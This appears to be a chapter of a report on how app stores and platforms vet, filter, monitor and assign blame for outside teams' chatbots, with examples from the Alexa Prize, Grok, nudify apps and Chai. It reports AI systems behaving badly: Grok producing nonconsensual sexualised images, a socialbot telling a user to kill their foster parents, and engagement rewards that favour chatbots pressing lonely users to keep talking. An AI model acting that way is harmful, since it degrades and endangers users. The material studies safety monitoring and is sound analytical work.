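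Some of the group's findings are more debatable. It counted bikini pictures as violations, citing Google's rule against apps that degrade or objectify people. The developer of a companion app replied that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition". A lawyer for another app said Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant. If Google's reviewers and outside testers interpret the rule differently, they will disagree about how many bad apps the review missed.

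### Grok

The stores faced a much larger developer in xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. In January 2026, news organisations reported that users of Musk's social network X were getting Grok to alter photos of women, and in some cases minors, to show them in bikinis or underwear. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) later examined about 50,000 conversations on X in which people had used Grok to generate images. About 3 percent of these conversations produced sexualised images of people without their consent, and such images appeared throughout the study period.

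Three US senators and a coalition of advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok's own app, but neither company did. Removing X would have been drastic, since it would have taken the social network away from people who had never used Grok. X first limited the image feature to paying users and later promised to stop it from putting people in revealing clothes.

Apple threatened to remove Grok's own app and approved an update only after xAI had added safeguards, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026). The threat may have worked. The app refused to undress anyone when the Tech Transparency Project tested it for its April report.

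But another app in Apple's store, from a developer in Tokyo, used Grok to generate images and did undress a test figure. The developer said he'd had "no idea" that the model could produce such extreme content, and he tightened the app's moderation settings. Apple's pressure on xAI had apparently protected users of one app without making the same model safe in others. A store that discovers a dangerous fault in a base model should probably retest other apps that use it. The Tokyo app's permission notice named xAI, so Apple's data rule could help the company find such apps.

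### The stores' defence

Apple and Google can fairly say that the task is large. Apple's 9.1 million submissions come to about 25,000 a day, and no reviewer can explore everything each app's model might produce. But the surveys suggest a much smaller job. The April survey covered 95 store listings, which a few employees could retest regularly. The stores also know which searches lead to these apps and which of the apps are advertising.

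By October both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress" and "deepnude". The Tech Transparency Project still found 135 nudify apps, which shows that blocking the most obvious words was not enough. Its total was higher than before partly because it used more search terms and tested more results, so the increase is not evidence that the number of nudify apps was growing.

Google also argues that it investigates and acts when it detects a violation or someone reports one. The removals after each survey support this, but by then the apps had already passed review and gained users. Apps that Apple and Google removed after the October tests also kept working on the test phones, so taking an app out of the store does not necessarily protect people from users who already have it.

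A report can also weaken a store's legal position, since the company can no longer say it didn't know. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). California law covers people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the creation of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Chiu's office told the companies they had been on notice for nearly a year that they were processing payments for illegal purchases (InternetUA, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*, 2026). Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. The letters state the city's legal position, and no court has ruled on it.

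The stores could also argue that a model may refuse a request during review and accept it a week later. If a model gives a forbidden answer to 1 request in 50, a reviewer who tries 10 requests has only an 18 percent chance of seeing a forbidden answer. This is a good defence for a chatbot that occasionally gives bad medical advice, but it hardly applies to a face-swap app with no filter, which will usually fail the first test.

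Apple has a better excuse when apps change after review. In November, it said that a group of disguised nudify apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that their developers had replaced the approved content afterwards (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). Apple had tightened its rules against this tactic on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the teenage accounts. The new rule gives Apple clearer grounds to expel a developer, but Apple still has to retest apps after release to discover such changes.

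### The same app inside an assistant

Suppose Larch, the phone company in the earlier examples, also runs an app store, and Dosewell publishes its drug-interaction chatbot there. Nadia searches for the app, sees Dosewell's name and installs it. She has good reason to think Larch checked the app, especially if Larch advertises its store as safe, but little reason to think Larch wrote the chatbot's answers.

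In the United States, this difference would help Larch against claims that treat Dosewell's chatbot as Larch's own product, but not against a claim that Larch reviewed the app carelessly. Larch's position would be weaker if its search results or advertisements had steered her to an app it knew was dangerous.

If Larch's assistant, Wren, relays answers from Dosewell's chatbot, Nadia may receive them without ever choosing Dosewell. A developer's mistaken age rating could also do more harm, because a parent who has blocked the app may not realise that a child can reach the same chatbot by talking to the phone. Someone who only hears the answer can't use the report button that Google requires, so Wren would need to accept spoken complaints and pass them on.

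Larch gains some control because it can stop sending questions to Dosewell immediately, whereas the app could keep working on Nadia's phone after Larch removed it from the store. But Larch's app store review would no longer be enough, because its reviewers tested Dosewell's answers on Dosewell's own screen, perhaps beside a warning to consult a pharmacist. Wren might shorten the answer and leave out the warning. Larch would need to ask the drug questions again through Wren before release, and Apple would need to do the same if it opened its unreleased Extensions system to outside chatbots.

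## Running outside teams' chatbots on live users

After release, a platform can monitor an outside team's chatbot, block some of its answers and switch it off. Amazon did this in the Alexa Prize, where university students' chatbots talked with Alexa customers in five contests between 2016 and 2023. Amazon and the students published descriptions of how the safeguards worked, but Amazon does not appear to have published how often they failed.

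### From faculty sign-off to public release

*Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the first contest, a team needed its faculty advisor's approval before it submitted a socialbot to Amazon. Amazon then put the socialbot through the certification that every Alexa skill needed. Ordinary certification was easy to get past, but Amazon demanded more of socialbots. According to *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021), an account of the University of Southern California's entry, socialbots had to decline requests for medical, financial or legal advice and refer the user to a better source, such as a human expert. If a user showed signs of distress, they had to reply with wording that Amazon supplied. In the last contest, Amazon also tested how each socialbot handled inappropriate and sensitive topics, according to *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg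 and colleagues, 2023).

Socialbots that passed went first to Amazon's employees and then to the public. The table shows the timetable in Amazon's rules for the 2022–23 contest.

| Stage | Planned dates | What a socialbot needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 14 November – 27 January | Submission for certification |
| Certification | 30 January – 10 February | Amazon's approval |
| Employee trial | 13 February – 3 March | Any minimums Amazon set for average rating, uptime and filtering of offensive content |
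| First public period | 6 March – 5 May | Any further minimums of the same kind |
| Semifinals | 8 May – 23 June | One of the two highest average ratings, or selection by Amazon |

The rules name these criteria but give no figures for them.

An employee trial will usually find common faults but often miss rare ones. Suppose employees hear 12,600 answers from a socialbot, roughly what 1,000 conversations would produce, and none is harmful. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 1 in 4,200, or about 240 in every million.

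A minimum average rating does even less for safety. If 10 customers out of 10,000 hear something horrible and give one star instead of 3.5, the average falls by only 0.0025.

Teams could keep changing their socialbots after certification, as with ordinary skills. By 2023, Amazon's software toolkit let them release a change in under five minutes, down from 20, so both fixes and new faults could reach customers quickly. Finalists had to keep their socialbots available for at least six months after Amazon announced the winner, and some of the students had presumably graduated by then.

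### What customers heard

A customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" first heard a short notice. At the public launch in May 2017, the notice announced "one of the socialbots being created by universities around the world" and explained how to end the chat. The socialbot then introduced itself only as an Alexa Prize socialbot.

Each team's chatbot spoke in Alexa's voice, because Amazon turned the team's text into speech. In 2023 Amazon still required the standard Alexa voice, though teams could add pauses or make it sound excited. Customers rated the conversation without knowing which university had built the chatbot, so that a famous name would not affect the score. Under the 2022–23 rules, Amazon could reveal the team after the customer rated the conversation.

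The notice clearly described the kind of software, but some customers may not have meant to start it. Carnegie Mellon's team found that people who asked specifically for the socialbot were much less likely to leave early than people who used general words such as "chat".

### Suspending a socialbot

Amazon monitored the socialbots by watching customers' conversations for failures and by sending simulated requests. If a socialbot stopped responding properly, Amazon's software removed it immediately. Amazon could also remove a socialbot that had said something profane or offensive.

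The team then received a notice and had to wait at least six hours. After that, it could put the socialbot back online itself once it had dealt with the problem. The delay gave students time to test a repair, but they also lost conversations during the contest, which was probably a more effective penalty than the indemnity they had signed. The later rules also let Amazon disregard ratings from conversations that broke its requirements.

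Amazon could reduce customers' exposure to bad socialbots without shutting any down. The 15 socialbots in the first contest varied greatly in quality, so in the early months Amazon sent more customers to those with better ratings. It gave them equal traffic in the semifinals to make the comparison fair. Sending customers to better-rated socialbots protects them from one that is bad most of the time, but not from a highly rated one that occasionally gives terrible responses.

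### "Kill your foster parents"

In 2017 a socialbot told a customer, "Kill your foster parents." The customer called the episode "a whole new level of creepy" in a review on Amazon's website. Amazon investigated and found that the socialbot had quoted a Reddit post without its context, according to the Reuters report *'Kill your foster parents'* (Dastin, 2018).

Reuters reported that socialbots had also talked to customers about sex acts and dog defecation. Heriot-Watt University's team trained its socialbot on Reddit comments and found that it developed a nasty personality. The students added guardrails to steer it away from risky subjects, but it still recited Wikipedia's entry on masturbation to a customer. Another socialbot described sexual intercourse using words such as "deeper", which are harmless in most sentences. A person familiar with that case thought it was almost impossible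 for a machine-learning model to catch such language.

In July 2018 Amazon discovered that a hacker in China had broken into a student team's socialbot and compromised a digital key that could have unlocked transcripts of its conversations. Amazon disabled the socialbot and made the students rebuild it with better security. The company said the attack had not affected its internal systems or any data that could identify customers.

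The transcripts did not include users' names, but people can reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Some later socialbots asked for personal information. Viola, the University of Southern California's entry, greeted returning users by name. *CASPR* (Basu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Texas at Dallas's socialbot stored the user's name with an identifier for the device. The 2022–23 rules barred socialbots from requesting any personal data.

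Three people told Reuters that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had occasionally ordered staff to shut down a socialbot. Another source said Bezos had approved testing the socialbots on customers and that Amazon accepted the risk of public blunders to improve Alexa faster. Amazon therefore took the risk knowingly, although students had built the software that went wrong.

Either the students or Amazon could have prevented the Reddit answer, which the press headline blamed on Alexa. The students had chosen the source and could have cleaned it, as Amazon encouraged teams to do. Amazon saw what all the socialbots said and could build one filter for every team.

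Amazon declined to discuss the specific blunders but told Reuters, without giving a rate, that such cases were "quite rare", especially given that millions of customers had used the socialbots. Ram and colleagues had similarly written, also without giving a rate, that the frequency of offensive answers "remained low".

Amazon probably had the data to calculate the rate of harmful answers. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018) reports that people labelled about 160,000 utterances from 15,000 conversations for the 2018 contest. If 1 answer in 1,000 had been harmful, that sample should have contained roughly a hundred harmful answers, enough for a decent estimate.

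Amazon published an error rate that combined irrelevant and inappropriate answers. The rate was 13.22 percent late in the 2017 semifinals and nearly a fifth lower a year later. It counted an irrelevant answer the same as one that told a user to kill their foster parents.

### A blocklist and then a trained classifier

Amazon's first live filter used a blocklist, which flags any sentence containing a forbidden word. The version its researchers later tested had about 800 words. A blocklist is quick and easy to understand, but it ignores context. Adding a word such as "devil" flags harmless sentences, while leaving it out lets some insults through.

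For the 2018 contest, Amazon gave teams a classifier trained on examples to separate sensitive sentences from harmless ones. In *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*, Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018) explain how they got the examples from Reddit with much less human work than labelling them all by hand.

They first ranked more than 5,000 Reddit forums by their share of blocklisted words. They then trained a preliminary classifier on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. From the most offensive forums, they took 7 million comments that this classifier rated as very likely toxic and 3 million that contained a blocklisted word. From the mildest forums, they took 10 million comments that contained no blocklisted words and that the classifier rated as probably harmless. They trained the final classifier on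 all 20 million comments.

They tested it on 5,929 utterances from an earlier Alexa Prize contest, which people had labelled by hand.

| | Blocklist | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive utterances caught | 24.6% | 92.0% |
| Harmless utterances wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Published F1 score | 63.0 | 95.5 |

The published F1 scores, given here out of 100, seem to average the results for sensitive and harmless utterances. For sensitive utterances alone, the paper's figures give F1 scores of about 39 for the blocklist and 91 for the classifier. The blocklist's published score of 63.0 therefore overstates how well it worked, since it missed three-quarters of the sensitive utterances.

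The classifier flagged some sentences that contain no offensive words, such as "Santa claus is the most elaborate lie ever told". But it missed "You've done so well for someone with your education level", as did every other model in the comparison.

The test has a serious limitation for judging socialbots. The published examples, such as "you're stupid" and "tell me something dirty", look like things customers said to a socialbot, and half of the test utterances had four words or fewer. A socialbot's answers are usually longer and come from different sources, so the classifier may have done better or worse on them.

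The classifier also screened for offensive language, not dangerous advice. "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with warfarin" contains nothing offensive, so the classifier would not have stopped the answer that put Nadia in hospital. Amazon dealt with medicine by keeping socialbots off the subject. Larch, the phone company in her case, could not do this with a chatbot meant to answer drug questions. It would need a separate check that blocked any answer saying two drugs are safe together unless a reliable database supported it.

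### False alarms

Students complained about filters that flagged harmless sentences. Cho and colleagues called Amazon's default classifier "too sensitive and often incorrect" and said it had flagged, for example, "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart". They replaced it with Detoxify, a free classifier that was more accurate in their own tests.

Basu and colleagues had similar trouble with their own list. Amazon required socialbots to filter a dozen sensitive subjects, including finance, religion and medicine, and the students made a list of phrases for them. Users became frustrated when they mentioned James Bond and the socialbot refused to continue, because a bond is also a financial product. The students exempted harmless phrases such as "Chinese food" and taught the software to treat a film title or a person's name as a single unit.

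Each team could choose its own filter. In the 2018 contest, some used Amazon's classifier, others trained their own, and a few relied on simple profanity checkers. Customers' protection therefore varied by team, even though every chatbot spoke in the same Alexa voice.

A chatbot can correctly detect a controversial remark and still reply poorly. Madrid's Team Thaurus argued that users feel ignored when a chatbot responds to such a remark by changing the subject. Its socialbot distinguished between kinds of controversial remark and let users express opinions without offering any of its own. Conversations that called for this feature had an average rating of 3.33 with it and 2.95 without it. The ratings measure satisfaction, not safety, but they suggest that a platform doesn't always have to choose between the two.

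### How much gets through

Amazon told Reuters that the three finalists in the 2018 contest had 1.7 million conversations between August and November, which allows a rough estimate of what a filter does at this scale. Late in the semifinals, the average conversation had 12.6 turns. If that average held and each turn included one answer from the socialbot, the finalists gave about 21.4 million answers.

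The rest of the calculation needs assumptions:

- 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful. This is a guess.
- The filter catches 95 percent of harmful answers, slightly better than the classifier did in its test.
- The filter wrongly blocks 3 percent of harmless answers, as in the test.

The chatbots would then give about 21,400 harmful answers. The filter would miss 5 percent of them, or about 1,070, which is one for every 1,600 conversations. It would also block 3 percent of the harmless answers, or about 640,000.

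| Change to the assumptions | Harmful answers that pass | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,070 | 642,000 |
| 1 answer in 100 is harmful | 10,700 | 636,000 |
| 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful | 107 | 643,000 |
| Filter catches 92% | 1,710 | 642,000 |
| Filter wrongly blocks only 1% | 1,070 | 214,000 |
| 14.6 turns per conversation (another average Amazon published) | 1,240 | 744,000 |
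| Blocklist instead of classifier (catches 24.6%, wrongly blocks 0.1%) | 16,200 | 21,400 |

Amazon's "quite rare" would fairly describe the first row, where about a thousand people could still have heard something harmful. The number of harmful answers that pass depends heavily on the guess about how many there are to begin with, a figure Amazon has not published. The number of false alarms changes little with that guess, because nearly all answers are harmless.

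Under the original assumptions, only about 3 percent of the blocked answers would be harmful. In the classifier's test, about nine in ten alarms were right. The share is much lower here because only 1 answer in 1,000 is sensitive, compared with a quarter of the test utterances.

Students on the Czech Technical University's Team Alquist had one language model play an abusive user and fed its remarks to several chatbots. Safety classifiers flagged 10 to 20 percent of the replies, and about a third of those flags were false alarms. A platform whose users are mostly polite should expect a much higher share of false alarms from the same filter.

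The harm a false alarm does depends on what the platform does next. If errors occurred at random, about one conversation in three would contain at least one wrongly blocked answer, but the user might never notice. Viola generated several possible answers to each remark, discarded any that looked offensive and chose from the rest, so a false alarm might only make it use its second-best answer. Wrongly flagging the user's own words was more awkward, because Viola replied to offensive remarks by saying that they made it uncomfortable. With Amazon's original classifier, Viola might have rebuked a user for boasting about winning at Mario Kart.

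A platform can let software discard doubtful answers automatically, but suspending a whole socialbot requires much better evidence. In the estimate, each finalist would set off roughly 2,000 false alarms a day. If every alarm took the socialbot offline for six hours, it would almost never be running. The platform therefore needs a stricter test or human review before it suspends an outside team's socialbot.

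The estimate also wrongly treats the filter's misses as random. A filter that can't detect that "deeper" is vulgar in one sentence will probably miss the next such sentence too. Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, told Reuters that Amazon could not anticipate every problem because sensitivities change, and said, "We are mostly reacting at this stage". A platform should therefore keep a sample of the answers that passed the filter and have people read it.

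Some students avoided part of the problem by generating text in advance. Stanford's team used a large language model to expand a map of possible conversations to more than 2,000 points, which people could inspect and correct before any customer heard them. Not every answer in an open-ended conversation can be prepared this way, but the method would suit users' most common questions, and it also makes replies faster.

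### Chai's contests

Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, accepts outsiders' models much faster and apparently with fewer checks. Developers submit language models, users talk to them, and the developers compete for shares of a $1 million prize, according to Chai's contest page. Chai (2024) reported in a white paper that developers had submitted 1,211 models by January 2024, nine months after the launch.

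A developer can enter with a single command, and Chai's software then downloads the model, runs some "sanity-checks" and prepares it for use within two or three minutes. The Alexa Prize timetable left more than five weeks between the deadline for submitting a socialbot and its first conversation with the public. Checks as quick as Chai's can show that a model runs, but are unlikely to show how it responds to someone in distress.

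Users in the app's "arena mode" rate the models, and developers win prizes based on their leaderboard positions. Chai measures success mainly by engagement, which it calculates from the time people spend in the app. It also looks at star ratings, whether a user asked for a different reply, and how long the conversation continued afterwards. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes an experiment in which different groups of users talked to different models, and the researchers compared engagement and how many users were still active after 30 days. Chai says that combining the best models from its contest raised engagement 68 percent above its level with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

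Rewarding engagement is risky because a chatbot that begs a lonely user to stay will probably score better than one that encourages the user to phone a friend, which may end the conversation. Amazon faced a milder version of this problem because it wanted socialbots that could hold a customer's attention for 20 minutes. In 2017 some teams added games and quizzes, which led to longer conversations and better ratings. Amazon told them to remove the games and banned the tactic the following year. A platform that chooses what to reward has to watch for such tactics, because outside teams will reasonably try to win.

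Chai has also described a "controller" that chooses which outside model should answer. It represents the model and the conversation as matching lists of numbers, multiplies each pair and adds the results. In Chai's example, the numbers stand for role-play, creativity and information. A model with values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.04 + 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.49 for a conversation with values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. The controller favors models with higher scores. A creative model that was occasionally cruel would score well unless one of the numbers measured safety.

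*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) describes a safety test for each new persona, meaning a character that the app offers. Software gives the persona thousands of logged conversations to continue, and a classifier checks its replies. Chai discards the persona if the results suggest it may be unsafe. This test is more thorough than the one Amazon's reviewers gave an ordinary skill, and Chai can easily repeat it. But it is unclear whether Chai also runs it on every newly submitted model.

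The test's results depend heavily on how many alarms Chai allows before discarding a persona. If a persona gives 3,000 replies and on average 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the test has a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful reply. But a classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless replies would also raise about 90 false alarms, compared with about three harmful replies. If Chai discarded a persona after a single alarm, it would have almost none left. If it allowed 100 alarms, this persona would usually pass. Someone would have to read the flagged replies to tell whether a persona was bad or had been flagged by chance.

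Chai has written that guardrails can "ruin an experience and frustrate users", and it announced that it had cut its "false-negative rate" by 80 percent while keeping safety constant. It probably meant false positives, the harmless replies that a filter blocks, because a false negative is normally a harmful reply that the filter misses, and missing fewer of those would make the app safer. An 80 percent cut means little without the starting rate, since it could be a fall from 5 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent.

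According to an interview with Chai in Latent Space, the company had 1.4 million daily users and was deploying more than 100 models a week. It had shortened its comparisons between models from three or four weeks to three or four hours. Chai had 11 employees at the time, so most of the checking must have been automatic. A few hours are enough to learn which model people prefer, but not to detect harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

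### After the Alexa Prize

Amazon held its last socialbot contest in 2023 and has since moved its university competitions to software development. The first Nova AI Challenge began in January 2025. Five university teams built AI coding assistants, and five others built automated attackers that tried to make the assistants misbehave (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). According to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*, the University of Illinois placed first among the defending teams and Purdue University first among the attacking teams. The Czech Technical University, whose Team Alquist had built socialbots, came second among the defending teams.

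Amazon invited up to ten teams to a second challenge, which started in December 2025. It offered each team $250,000, as it had in the last socialbot contest, and Amazon's *Call for Proposals* also promised monthly computing credits. This time the assistants had to build and extend web applications over several rounds of instructions, under Amazon's rules. The organisers planned to hold the finals in September 2026 and announce the winners in October, according to the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*.

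Having rival teams attack a chatbot has a clear advantage over waiting for customers to complain, because no customer has to hear the bad answer first. Attackers look for rare failures on purpose and can find some that thousands of friendly conversations would miss. But they look for failures they expect, and a team seems unlikely to test whether a chatbot would read out a Reddit post about foster parents.

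## Telling users who is speaking and tracing the fault after harm

Customers who chatted with an Alexa Prize socialbot heard that a university had built it, but not which one. Any platform that puts an outside team's chatbot behind its own assistant can name the team before the conversation, with each answer, afterwards or never. The choice affects how much users trust an answer and where they can complain if it harms them.

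### When to name the outside team

If the platform names the outside team that built the model before a conversation starts, users can decline before telling a stranger anything private. But users forget an opening notice, and it goes out of date if the assistant switches to another team's model mid-conversation.

Labeling each answer with the name of its source solves that problem. The label barely intrudes on a screen, but hearing "according to Dosewell" twenty times quickly becomes tiresome, so a voice assistant might announce the name only when the source changes.

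Naming the team only after users have rated the conversation, as in the Alexa Prize, keeps the team's reputation from biasing the ratings. If a famous university's name adds 0.2 stars to a chatbot that is really 0.1 stars worse than its rival, the worse chatbot will win. Users can still be told that an outsider built the chatbot without learning which team it was. A user who hangs up after a horrible answer may miss the name at the end, but the platform can put it in the conversation history. Delaying the name works well for a trial of small talk but poorly for medical advice.

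A platform that never names the outside team can argue that the name would only confuse people, because the platform has tested the product, will repair it and accepts the blame. This argument is reasonable if those claims are true. But withholding the name loses the platform some legal protection, because it strengthens a claim of apparent agency, and users lose the chance to avoid a team they distrust. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act doesn't forbid withholding the name.

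### What Alexa users recognised

Most users get the wrong idea about who is speaking when the platform doesn't tell them. In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, Major, Huang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 237 people in the spring of 2019, of whom 103 were university students and 134 were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. About half owned an Alexa device.

The researchers first asked whether Amazon programs everything Alexa says. It doesn't, but 62.4 percent thought so. Owners did worse, at 68.9 percent, which implies about 56 percent for everyone else. (Major and colleagues misread their statistical test here. They took a p-value below 0.05 to mean that the answers did not depend on ownership, when it is evidence that they did.)

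Participants then watched someone say the name "Benji" to a bedtime-story skill the researchers had built. The skill's developer would receive the name, but 41.4 percent of participants thought only Amazon would know it.

Next, the researchers told participants that outsiders build many skills, then played clips to see whether they could pick these out. While 79.7 percent recognised a *Jeopardy* quiz as an outsider's, only 33.3 percent recognised a skill that gave baseball scores, and 3.0 percent recognised one that appeared to switch on parental controls but didn't. Another clip fooled 88.6 percent with a fake system message telling the user to hold down a button to reconnect to Wi-Fi, which would actually have reset the device.

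The test was artificial, because participants watched clips instead of choosing skills themselves, and the researchers designed the fakes to deceive. But participants had an advantage over ordinary users, since the researchers had just told them what to look for. More recently, *Do Users Really Know Alexa?* (Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the Alexa users surveyed did not understand the security implications of dealing with third parties by voice.

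Major and colleagues proposed that Alexa play a chime when it switches to an outsider's skill, or give outsiders' skills a different voice. The *Jeopardy* skill used the voice of the show's host, which may be why so many people recognised it. Major and colleagues also suggested keeping hardware settings out of voice control, so that no skill could plausibly offer to change them. They did not test these remedies and acknowledged that extra sounds and voices would interrupt the seamless conversation Amazon wants. The platform would also have to stop skills from playing the chime themselves. Amazon already reserves control of the coloured light on its speakers, but none of the participants who explained their answers mentioned it.

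### Whom people blame

After an error, people tend to blame the company they were dealing with. YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information. Fifty-four percent named the company using the chatbot, and 26 percent named the chatbot's developer.

Naming the outside team may do little to change this. Gu, Fu and Bai (2025), in *Why Platforms Become Scapegoats*, analysed 24,183 complaints and ran four experiments about online services that individuals provide through platforms. Customers shifted responsibility to the platform even after recognising that the provider had caused the problem. They did so more when the failure was severe and when the platform was heavily involved in the transaction. Both conditions would apply if an assistant gave dangerous advice in its own voice.

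Other industries show the opposite result. In *It's all your fault!*, a study of food delivery, diners blamed restaurants more than delivery platforms. Dunn, Jensen and Ralston (2021), in *Attribution of Responsibility after Failures within Platform Ecosystems*, studied phone failures whose origin was unclear. According to an earlier version of their paper, *Blame Attribution after Failures within Platform Ecosystems*, people put most of the blame on the app. Clearer boundaries between the phone's components shifted blame from the operating system to the device. The results may differ because people choose a restaurant or an app by name, whereas an assistant often chooses the outside team for them.

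Describing an AI system in more detail can also shift blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. Participants rated the user's causal role at 51 out of 100. When the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's rating fell to 25. The tool, which was closest to the harm, was rated 78, and the model 69. An outside team whose add-on carries out a bad plan might likewise be seen as the main cause, although the experiment did not assign the parts to different companies.

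Some people blame the AI itself, which can cost the victim money. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases about invented accidents. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. In at least one case, 36 percent gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked for a new division.

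One participant originally gave the victim 10 percent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the participant gave the victim 25 percent, the deployer 30 and the user 45. If the loss were $100,000 and the court simply deducted the victim's share, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. Many may only have scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, blame still shifted to the victim or user in 27 percent of the judgments. The experiment treated the deployer and the model's developer as one company, so it can't show how jurors would divide fault between a platform and an outside developer.

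A company's reputation may depend less on who was at fault than on how it responds. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, showed 586 Americans news about a fictional airline's faulty chatbot. The news blamed the airline, the developer, the chatbot or its users. The airline then denied responsibility and blamed the users. When it did so sympathetically, its reputation averaged about 4.3 out of 7, whoever the news had blamed. Without sympathy, its reputation averaged 4.0 when the news had also blamed users and 3.5 otherwise. Fear of bad publicity is therefore a weak reason to expect a platform to investigate honestly.

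No published experiment appears to have shown people the same harmful answer with and without the outside team's name. Research on other labels suggests that naming the team would have only a modest effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. A constant banner disclosing that the chatbot was AI made no significant difference to how they saw it. Banners that warned of the flattery lowered their trust slightly but did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

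### A procedure for tracing the fault

Users can't be expected to work out who made the mistake, so the companies have to. An investigator can add the assistant's parts one at a time and see when the harmful answer becomes common. This method extends the comparison between custom GPTs and their base models.

1. Preserve the whole conversation, because an earlier remark may have shaped the answer. Save the exact versions of the model, instructions, database and filters, and the settings that control how much the model's answers vary.
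2. Rerun the conversation on the base model alone.
3. Add the outside team's layer, meaning its instructions, files and connected services, and run the conversation again.
4. Add the platform's persona, routing and filters, and run it once more. If the assistant can send messages or spend money, use test accounts.
5. Repeat every stage many times. Have people grade the answers without knowing which stage produced them.
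6. List everyone who could have stopped the answer, including those who did not cause it.

The repetition matters because the model's answers vary. If a fault appears in 15 percent of runs, ten reruns will miss it about one time in five.

### An example with 200 runs

Suppose Omar, who takes warfarin, asks the Wren assistant on his Larch phone whether he can take ibuprofen. Wren replies, "Some people take them together." Omar takes both and is hospitalized with a bleeding stomach. The answer came from Dosewell's chatbot, which runs on Tarn's base model. An investigator reruns Omar's conversation 200 times at each stage.

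| Stage | Harmful answers | Rate | Plausible range for the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn's base model alone | 2 | 1% | 0.1–3.6% |
| With Dosewell's layer | 3 | 1.5% | 0.3–4.3% |
| With Larch's persona, routing and filters | 30 | 15% | 10–21% |

The increase from 2 to 3 harmful answers is too small to show that Dosewell's layer raised the rate. With five harmful answers in total, a gap of one between the two stages is the smallest possible. If the layer did raise the rate from 1 to 1.5 percent, the investigator would need roughly 7,700 runs at each stage to have a good chance of detecting it.

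If Larch's layer had no effect, however, chance would produce an increase as large as the one from 3 to 30 less than once in 500,000 tries. Something Larch added made the harmful answer about ten times as common.

To find the cause, the investigator removes Larch's changes one at a time. Suppose the count falls to 4 when the instruction to keep spoken answers under 15 words is removed. The saved text shows that Dosewell's chatbot had written, "Usually not. Some people take them together under a doctor's supervision, but the combination can cause serious bleeding." To stay under the limit, Wren had cut the warning about bleeding and kept the reassuring part.

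The test can't prove that this happened in any particular conversation. About 3 of the 30 harmful answers would probably have occurred anyway, so there is roughly a 90 percent chance that Larch's layer caused Omar's. The saved text from his conversation would be better evidence than the reruns.

It also doesn't prove that Larch's instruction is dangerous by itself. The instruction might be harmless with a chatbot that puts its warning first. The investigator could check by running Larch's layer directly on Tarn's model, without Dosewell. If the count dropped back to 2 or 3, the harm would come from the combination of Larch's instruction and Dosewell.

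That matters for the last step of the procedure. Larch could have tested the drug questions through Wren, or exempted medical answers from the word limit. Dosewell could have begun with a plain "No", or required Larch by contract to keep its warnings. Tarn could perhaps have reduced the 1 percent, but it could not have stopped Wren from cutting a sentence.

Who must pay depends on the law and the contracts, even when the cause is clear. If Dosewell signed an indemnity as broad as the one in OpenAI's app terms, Larch could try to make Dosewell pay for harm caused by Larch's own instruction. If the counts had been 30 at every stage, the fault would have begun with Tarn, but Omar could still have a good claim against Larch for releasing the chatbot without testing it. The reruns mainly show what to repair, but they also give the companies evidence to use in a dispute.

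### The records each party needs

No single company can carry out this procedure using only its own records. For example, when an Alexa skill runs on a developer's server, Amazon transcribes the request and selects the skill, as Abdi and colleagues explain. Amazon can therefore log the request and the response, but not how the skill produced the response.

| Party | What it needs to keep |
|---|---|
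| Platform | The text it sent to the outside team, the text it got back and the answer the user received; the routing decision; what the filters blocked or allowed; versions of its persona, routing and filters |
| Outside team | Versions of its code, instructions and database; what it sent to the base model and what came back |
| Base-model developer | The model version and settings for each request; working copies of retired models |
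| User | A screenshot or saved conversation, with the time |

If a company can keep only one of these, the most useful is probably the platform's copy of the text it received from the outside team. In Omar's case, that copy alone would show that Dosewell had included a warning.

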